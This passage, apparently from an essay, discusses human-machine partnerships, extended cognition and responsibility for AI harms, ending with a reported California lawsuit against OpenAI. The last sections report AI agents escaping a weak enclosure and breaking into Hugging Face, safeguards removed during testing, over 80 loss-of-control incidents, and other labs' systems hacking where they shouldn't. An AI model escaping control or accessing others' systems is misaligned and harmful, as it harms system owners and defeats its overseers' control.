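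His best example is the American college entrance exam of the 1970s. A computer scored it, so it could measure only what students could show by marking squares with a pencil. Many students spent much of their last school year practising for it. An official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that if the exam left out writing, schools wouldn't value writing and teachers wouldn't require it. The exam was supposed to measure education, but schools began to aim at whatever it measured. Nobody had decided that writing was unimportant, and the exam itself had no goals.

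Winner thought large organizations did the same on a bigger scale. After NASA put men on the moon, it needed a new reason to exist, and its supporters argued that the country shouldn't break up such a capable team. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. Winner said the resulting needs weren't autonomous, because the companies that met them had also done much to create them. He didn't call the needs false, since someone who wants an automatic garage door really does want one.

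### Fate and bribery

Critics object that such accounts make human choices look like fate. Winner himself quotes the remark that "a new device merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and his historical examples support it. Hero of Alexandria built a simple steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy, and his cart on wooden rails was used only to carry a god onto the stage in plays.

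Winner replied that he had never claimed the car "literally drives itself". He accepted that people desire, think and decide at every step, and that they sometimes choose a goal first and then find the means to achieve it. He objected that defenders of free choice stop there and never ask why people keep making the same choices.

That is a reasonable reply, but Winner's way of writing invites the objection. In his account "the system" seeks missions and discovers crises, and it matters little who is in charge, because any intelligent person with the same information would have to make much the same decisions. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. The aircraft company Lockheed paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands to sell its planes, which would have been unnecessary if the officials had had no choice.

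Reverse adaptation explains why some choices come to seem obvious, but it doesn't show that people couldn't have chosen differently. A teacher could have kept teaching essays, though her students' scores would have dropped somewhat. The prospect of that drop is enough to explain her decision without assuming it was inevitable, and somebody could have made the drop smaller by changing the exam.

### People as a machine's notebook

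Winner's teachers adjusted to a machine without becoming part of its processing. Smart describes a closer relationship in his account of human-extended machine cognition, in which a machine draws on people as an outside resource. Clark had kept the human organism at the centre of the extended mind. Smart points out that internet connections work in both directions, so the phone a person uses to reach online services also gives those services access to her.

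One of the systems he discusses is VizWiz, which lets a blind person send a photograph from a phone and get a description from strangers almost at once. The strangers arguably extend the blind person's perception, as the notebook extends Otto's memory. Suppose a photo-sorting program takes the blind person's place. When it can't classify a picture, it sends the picture to whoever is online and acts on the answer. The people are available, easy to reach and trusted. By Clark's criteria, they qualify as part of the program's processing about as well as the notebook qualifies as part of Otto's memory.

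Smart expects two objections. The first is that machines don't think, so there is no machine cognition to extend. He answers that most philosophers who take minds to be physical won't rule out machine cognition in principle, which is true but doesn't show that any existing program has it. The second is that people are too unreliable to serve as components, because they go to bed or lose interest. Smart answers that the internet is now so much a part of social life that some people are always available, even if no particular person is. This is a better answer, although it means the program can replace any one of them without disruption.

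The photograph program also raises the difficulty that Smart and colleagues found in Digital Andy. A company arranged for the program to consult people, and unless the program seeks their answers for some goal of its own, we could just as easily say that the company is using both the program and the people. Being a resource for someone else's thinking also doesn't have to be bad for anyone. A volunteer who describes a photograph for a blind stranger is such a resource, and she can stop whenever she likes.

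### The reverse centaur

Many workers can't stop whenever they like. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2025) defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur as a machine that uses a person as its assistant. He also calls the person in that position a reverse centaur. The Indian Express' *Who benefits from AI?* mentions his example from the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, in which the main characters have to take chocolates off a conveyor belt and wrap them. The belt doesn't think, so a person can become a machine's assistant even when the machine has no cognition in Smart's sense.

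Doctorow's main example is a summer supplement that the publisher Hearst produced in 2025. It recommended books that a chatbot had made up. Readers mocked the freelance writer whose name was on the list. Then the journalist Jason Koebler noticed that the same man had written nearly all of the 64-page supplement. When Koebler made such lists as an intern, he and two other interns worked under an experienced journalist and had the support of a fact-checking department. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, but he argues that one person couldn't have done so much work without AI, or checked the results properly.

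Doctorow contrasts this with his own search for a remark he had heard on a podcast. He used the speech-recognition program Whisper to transcribe the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, searched the text, and checked the quotation against the recording. He chose the tool, had time to check the result, and could have given up on it if it had failed. In ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, a review of his 2026 book on the subject, he says that "power relationships" matter more than a device's technical characteristics. The review gives the example of delivery drivers working under an AI system that dictates their pace and tracks their every move. Haraway described something similar in her informatics of domination, where people become components that others can rearrange.

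The contrast is useful, but it doesn't separate choosing a tool from having time to check it. A hospital might require a nurse to use software that checks drug doses, but give her plenty of time to question its warnings. The software assists her even though she didn't choose it. A freelancer might freely choose to use AI to take on five times as many commissions, and end up as unable to check his work as the man at Hearst.

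Doctorow also says that centaurs use AI only as far as it is useful, which assumes that they can tell when it is. A randomized trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on projects they knew well. When allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, they took 19 per cent longer, but they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones, but the developers' mistake still shows that a tool can feel helpful while slowing its user down.

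Solove (2026) argues in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* that talk of AI as an uncontrollable monster hides the people who create and deploy it, an objection that also applies to Winner. Solove is right about the supplement, since people at a publishing company decided how many writers to pay. But he also calls AI a tool under people's control, and people can deploy a system for their own purposes and still fail to control it, as happened with the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

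### Three comparisons

A person who works with a machine may become more capable, only produce more, or add nothing to what the machine would have done alone. We need four measurements to tell these outcomes apart. H is how well she does a task alone, M is how well the machine does it alone, T is how well they do it together, and H′ is how well she does it alone after a period of working with the machine.

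| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H′ is higher than H | She has gained ability |
| T is higher than H, but H′ is not | She has gained output only |
| T is no higher than M | She contributes nothing to the result |

More than one of these can be true at once. Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe a user who takes a program's translation unchanged. She gains output and contributes nothing, but she may also gain ability if she studies the translation's phrases.

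### Chess with a partner

Chess players have tried such partnerships for longer than almost anyone, and chess results are easy to measure. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while world champion, described the early years in The New York Review of Books in 2010. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer at each player's side. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Two short matches can't prove this, but if he was right, the computers extended Topalov's abilities more than his own.

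In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any team of people and computers. A strong player with an ordinary laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, so people were still contributing something. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters with better equipment. They contributed skill in using the computers more than knowledge of chess, and Kasparov credited their win to how well they got the machines to look deeply into the right positions.

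It is hard to say exactly when chess programs, called engines, caught up with these teams. Gwern puts the turning point around 2007, about a year before the main series of freestyle tournaments ended. Researchers can still compare the recorded moves, but they need an engine to evaluate them. According to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an earlier version of the comparison used the engine Rybka 3, which may have favoured the moves of the many teams that had played with older versions of Rybka. The comparison therefore had to be repeated with a different engine.

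People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use engines. In 2016 The Washington Times quoted the new world champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, as saying that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines. But a person could still add to what the engine found. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes a 2017 game in which he beat the reigning Russian champion with a new twelfth move. The move would have seemed to lose a piece if a person or engine looked only a short way ahead.

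Edwards says that engines built on neural networks have since changed this. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, whereas Hans Berliner had won the fifth with twelve more. One of Edwards's wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now sometimes end without any wins.

Those draws show that a champion can rarely add enough to beat another well-equipped player, but they don't directly show that a person adds nothing, because both sides have a person and an engine. For some years, a person's main job on a chess team was to choose which program to follow when programs disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

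People who could no longer improve an engine's moves could still learn from them. Kasparov notes that Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and that nobody beat this record until 1991. Players then beat it twenty times in under two decades, and Sergey Karjakin earned the title at twelve. Kasparov credits databases of millions of games and strong programs that children can play against at home. Other changes in professional chess may have helped, but his explanation is plausible, because a child who plays an engine every evening has to find her own moves and improves a good deal by doing so.

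### When the machine is the better partner

Chess is only one task. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, and Margondai and colleagues report the results. To compare experiments that used different scales, Vaccaro's team expressed each difference in a standard unit called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / spread of scores.

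If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored about 2.3 points lower.

| The team compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

So people usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was the better partner, they tended to make its results worse. A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose an AI system gets 90 answers in 100 right and a person working alone gets 70. She reviews the system's answers and overrules 20 of them. Five of those were wrong, and she corrects them. The other fifteen were right, and she spoils them. The team then scores

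90 + 5 − 15 = 80,

which is better than she would have done alone and worse than the machine. To improve on it, she would have to be right more often than the machine in the cases where she overrules it.

Most of the experiments behind these averages used simple systems that predate current language models, and they differed enormously. Margondai and colleagues estimate that 97.7 per cent of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so an average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

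Later research found a similar pattern in medicine. Doctors who diagnosed cases with the help of GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 for doctors without it and 92 for GPT-4 alone. The doctors may have gained so little because they gave too little weight to GPT-4's answers, as radiologists did with an AI system's predictions in another experiment. Radiologists in a separate experiment trusted AI too much. When they received wrong suggestions about mammograms that supposedly came from an AI system, their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

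A better machine can also make people less careful. Recruiters who assessed job applications with help from a high-quality AI system did worse than recruiters given a system that researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Presumably the recruiters with the better system saw less reason to read the applications themselves.

The models in these experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026. If the pattern holds, stronger models will move more tasks into the last row of the table, where the person makes the results worse. That would be a good reason to let the machine do such tasks alone, but people would still be needed to decide what counts as a good answer, as the researchers did in these experiments. For example, a patient may prefer a less effective treatment that lets her keep working, and a model can score well on diagnosis without anyone learning her preference.

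### When the machine is switched off

All these experiments compare the team's results with those of someone working alone. They don't show what happens to a person's own ability, or H′. The best-known field evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared only examinations done without AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found adenomas fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

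This would be a serious loss of skill if AI had caused it. But Budzyń and colleagues observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors to use AI at random. Margondai and colleagues report that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. Budzyń's team also didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search. There was no significant fall in the number of adenomas per examination or in the detection of advanced growths, though one would expect these to fall if the doctors had become worse at looking.

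An earlier randomized trial found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, so it seems odd that doctors would come to depend on it. They might still look less carefully if they expected the software to do it for them, but nobody has shown that this happened.

Studies of other tools have linked them to both losses and gains in mental ability. Pilots who fly highly automated aircraft largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. People who habitually use satellite navigation have poorer spatial memory, and it declines faster over three years. But two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A review of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although people whose memory is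 failing may simply stop using computers.

The tasks a person keeps doing herself probably matter more than whether she uses a tool. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a driver with a navigation app can go years without choosing a route. A language model can leave its user in either position, depending on whether she uses it to generate questions about a draft she has written or to write the draft for her.

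She may not notice which of these is happening. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) describes people who keep asking AI for explanations and comparisons but write and decide very little. He proposes that fluent answers can increase how much people think they know faster than how much they actually know. The theory has no data behind it yet, but she could easily mistake a gain in output for a gain in ability, because both let her finish work she couldn't have finished before. She would have to do some of the work without the machine to tell the difference.

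Margondai and colleagues conclude that people should concentrate on judgement, meaning both deciding what to aim for and checking whether the machine has achieved it. They think that the skill of checking fades without practice, but that deciding what to aim for is less obviously at risk. Winner's exam suggests that it is at risk in another way, because teachers who still knew how to teach writing had less reason to do so once a machine scored the exam. Similarly, a scientist might start to choose questions that her AI agents can answer quickly, and spend her career on them even though she can still judge which questions matter more.

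## Who is responsible for what a person and a machine do together?

A scientist who lets AI agents choose her questions still puts her name on the papers, and her colleagues will expect her to explain any wrong results. This is easy to justify with a simple tool, because someone who breaks a window with a hammer has broken it herself. But if the agents are more like hired experts, their maker might share the blame. So whether a tool is part of its user seems to affect who is responsible.

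Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, introduce the problem with an imaginary young athlete, Ilari, who has ADHD. When he becomes anxious he sometimes bullies his teammates, though he tries hard not to, and his coach blames the condition more than him. Then he gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an attack and reminds him to calm himself, and his behaviour improves. He might deserve less credit for staying calm now that it takes less effort, or he might deserve as much as before because he always meant well. Telakivi and colleagues think that without the watch, ordinary decency demanded more of Ilari than duty requires of anyone. If so, he has less of an excuse for lapses when he has the watch.

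### Six imaginary users

Telakivi and colleagues also ask whether a device can make someone a moral agent, or stop them from being one, at least in some part of life. They adapt three conditions from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent can make free choices, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. For each condition, they imagine one person who meets it with the help of an AI extender and another who fails to meet it because of one.

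| Condition | Helped by a device | Undermined by a device |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari's shirt helps her control her impulses | Reko's assistant organizes his days until his choices are no longer his own |
| Deliberation on moral reasons | Riku's helmet detects other people's emotions | Jari's memory enhancer shows him events that never happened |
| Motivation and ability to act | Lisa's pump lifts her mood when she can't act on a decision | Sari's "moral enhancer" guides her until she no longer cares about acting well |

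Riku wants to respond well to other people's emotions, but he can't read them in their behaviour, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. The helmet analyses faces, movements and tone of voice, and with practice he learns to use its information when he decides what to do. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he has become morally responsible in a new class of situations. This benefits him, but it also means that if the helmet indicates that a colleague is close to tears and he carries on teasing her, he can no longer say that he didn't know.

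Jari has a normal memory, but self-help books have convinced him that he could be better. He buys a device that helps him recall more of his past in more detail, and at first he enjoys it. Then it starts producing false memories, much as chatbots make up facts, and places real people in incidents that never took place. Suppose he "remembers" his brother stealing from their mother and stops speaking to him. Jari may reason as carefully as ever, but he starts from a false memory. Telakivi and colleagues say that he can no longer deliberate adequately and that the device has undermined his status as a moral agent.

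That seems too strong for a few false memories. People often act on false beliefs, and a reasonable mistake usually excuses what they did without casting doubt on whether they are moral agents. Telakivi and colleagues themselves list mistakes among the conditions that excuse an action, and serious mental disorder among those that exempt a person from responsibility. Jari would be exempt, rather than excused, only if the false memories became so numerous that he couldn't correct them.

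### Help on the inside, harm on the outside

Telakivi and colleagues notice that they describe the two groups differently, although people in both depend on closely coupled devices. They say that Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent, though Riku alone was not one in those situations. But they describe Jari as a moral agent whom his memory enhancer is holding back, which treats the device as something outside him.

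They defend this by distinguishing the parts of a thinking system from the parts of an agent. They argue that if certain capacities make someone a moral agent, then whatever supplies those capacities is part of the agent. By this argument the helmet is part of the agent because it supplies such a capacity, whereas the enhancer takes one away.

Doctors count a kidney as part of the system that cleans the blood, but not a kidney stone, although both are inside the patient. A kidney that is failing still counts as part of that system. Jari's enhancer is more like the failing kidney than the stone, because he used it to remember things and it worked for a while.

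The helmet raises the same difficulty, since it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it reads a colleague's face correctly on Monday and mistakes her grief for boredom on Tuesday. Taken strictly, the principle would make the helmet part of Riku on Monday but not on Tuesday, although he wears and trusts it in the same way on both days. A more sensible rule would count a device as part of the agent if it supports the capacity reliably over time. But then the enhancer was probably part of Jari during the good months, and it is hard to see why its first mistake should change that. Haraway held that people are responsible for the boundaries they draw, and here they could avoid blame by moving the boundary whenever something goes wrong.

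We don't need to settle where the boundary is to judge Jari. If someone snaps at her children because of an undiagnosed brain tumour, people will excuse her when they learn the cause, even though the tumour was inside her. A driver who knows that her brakes are worn can't excuse a crash by pointing out that the brakes aren't part of her. In both cases we want to know what the person knew and what she could have done about it. Telakivi and colleagues similarly say that the responsibility of their three harmed users depends partly on whether they chose the device and understood its risks. They add that giving up such a device can be hard, because the user may have lost the skill it replaced or may live in a society that assumes everyone has one.

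### The recruiter and her software

Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes and colleagues for the view that the biggest questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether we class a device as part of the mind or as an outside influence. Clowes and colleagues actually made the weaker claim that some concerns, such as who may read a person's online data, remain either way. One of their examples suggests that responsibility might not be one of these concerns.

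In that example, a recruitment consultant called Janet relies so heavily on an AI system to assess candidates that it meets the criteria for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by sex or ethnicity. On the embedded view, Janet used an opaque tool, so attention turns to its developer. On the extended view, the decisions came from her own mind, and people are normally responsible for such decisions. Clowes and colleagues compare her with Anna, an architect who designs in drawing software and whose buildings nobody would credit to the software's maker.

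But Anna can see what she is drawing and change it, whereas Janet may have no way to detect the bias. We would need to find out whether anyone had warned her about the system, whether she could have compared its choices with her own, and whether her employer would have let her ignore it. The answers would be the same on either view. So the stronger claim, which Telakivi and colleagues attributed to Clowes and colleagues, may be closer to the truth about responsibility than the example suggests. The view people choose could still affect whom they investigate first, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the view that makes them start with Janet.

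### Theft or assault?

The way we class a device might matter more when its user is the victim. In a passage that Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, quotes, Chalmers wrote that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, give the argument in full:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
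2. A device outside the body can be such a part, if it is properly integrated with her thinking.
3. So intentionally damaging such a device is plausibly personal assault.

They draw the first premise partly from a British legal precedent under which injury to "those parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties" counts as bodily injury. But the precedent is about parts of the body, so a judge could accept that someone's mind extends into her laptop and still deny that the laptop is part of her body.

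Carter and Palermos's most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colours, who wears a device fixed to his skull that turns them into sounds. The British passport authorities let him keep it on for his photograph. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them at a demonstration tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the police had scrambled his perception of colour without otherwise hurting him. It would be odd to treat this as mere property damage. But pulling at something fixed to a man's skull is already an attack on his body, so the example does little to show that damaging a laptop would be one.

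Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose malicious software ruins two laptops. One is new, and the other belongs to someone who has spent two years arranging it to suit how he works. They consider only the second owner a victim of assault. One objection is that he can buy another laptop and restore his files. They reply that if being replaceable made something mere property, cutting off someone's arm would become property damage once artificial arms worked as well as natural ones. They concede that backups weaken the case for protecting today's hardware in this way, but not the case for protecting the online accounts that hold the backups. They ask only that people take the idea seriously.

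Their test for integration is two-way coupling, which excludes a list of phone numbers that someone only looks up. Yet they also appeal to people with dementia who use their phones in place of memory. A man with dementia who mostly looks up names and addresses might lose far more when someone smashes his phone than the owner of the customized laptop loses, yet have a weaker claim under this test to have suffered an assault.

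Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that the extended view gives us no advantage here. Either "assault" is just a new name for the damage, or defenders of the extended view wrongly assume that the right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. The objection is a good one, because a shove in a queue can be an assault but is a much smaller wrong than destroying the machine through which a paralysed man speaks. The seriousness of the harm explains the difference, and we can measure that without deciding whether the machine is part of his mind.

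The law does need categories, though, because they affect which claims a victim can bring. Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, starts from a legal doctrine that protects things closely connected with a person's body, such as clothing and glasses, as part of the person. She argues that it should also cover objects that extend the mind, so that damaging one would resemble battery, and taking information from one would resemble compelled speech or self-incrimination. But courts can protect a device for other reasons. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might think phones were part of human anatomy, but the court didn't have to decide that they were part of anyone's mind.

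Stronge is more concerned about the companies that make phones than about people who steal them. He asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's own mind and to find advertisements in it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, changing an AI extender is like changing a brain, so a manufacturer needs the user's informed consent. Clowes and colleagues show that this could put companies in an awkward position. Fixing a security flaw may disrupt the way people have learned to think with the device, but leaving it exposes them to attack. The company would also have to watch users closely to find out which of them depend on the device enough to count as extended, which is one of the things the principle was supposed to prevent.

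### When nobody seems to be in control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described machines for which it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible. People are normally held responsible for what a machine does because they control it, and Matthias thought that control requires being able to predict what the machine will do. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory can change the rules by which it acts. Its maker can't foresee what it will learn, and its operator may not understand the new rules. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

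He demands more foresight than responsibility requires. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict which visitor it will bite, but she knows tigers bite and she needs a strong fence. Makers and operators can likewise know what kind of harm a learning machine might do without knowing when or how. A gap in responsibility remains where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, or where many people each made a small and reasonable contribution to it. Even then, the law can require someone to pay for the damage without blaming anyone, as it does in many countries for defective products.

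The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different danger, that people will find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system's reputation. This person is usually whoever was nearest to the controls, even if she had little control.

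One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, at night and with unreliable readings, and they put the plane into a stall. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left crews with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to this crew when flying by hand was especially difficult. Blaming the crash only on pilot error leaves out the people who designed and approved this division of work between crew and autopilot.

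Janet could become a moral crumple zone too. If we use the extended mind thesis to describe the biased software as part of her mind, we make its faults hers and protect the developer. The freelance writer behind Hearst's list of invented books was in a similar position. He deserved some of the blame, but the publisher had arranged the work.

### The chatbot and the airline

Businesses have also tried to pass responsibility to the machine itself. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline then refused the reduction because he had not applied before the flight. According to a BBC report quoted in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's legislators, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate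 legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said. The case was easy because the airline had chosen to use the chatbot and a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website less than another. The airline's argument about the link is more interesting because it would have made the customer the crumple zone. Almost any company could make the same argument, since the correct information is usually somewhere on its site.

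California has since barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The legislators' briefing says that nobody was known to have won a case with this defence. Business groups worried that the law would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about how a system behaved, and an amendment made clear that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. So the law doesn't remove Matthias's problem, because a company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system would do.

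### California and OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to a much larger case. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, mainly over the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack". OpenAI had described it as a warning that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Both descriptions could be fair. Someone who leaves a tiger's cage open doesn't direct the tiger, but people may reasonably hold her responsible for what it does.

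California's case is about what OpenAI itself did, so it doesn't depend on treating the agents as extensions of the company. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards to test them, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two legal claims. One is unfair competition, which covers both misleading statements about safety and access to other people's systems. The other is public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community. California wants court orders to stop the conduct, repayment of any profits from it, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on any of this.

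The complaint calls OpenAI's models unpredictable and the attack "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions can be true, for the same reason that Matthias's argument demands too much. OpenAI might have had no idea that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but still have had good reason to expect that models skilled at hacking would get out of a weak enclosure and hack something. California will have to show that OpenAI had good reason to expect this before July, since almost anything can look foreseeable afterwards.

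*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta telling reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

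The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were necessarily attacks. If many of them happened before July, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected another, but later incidents would show little about what it knew at the time. California says that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.
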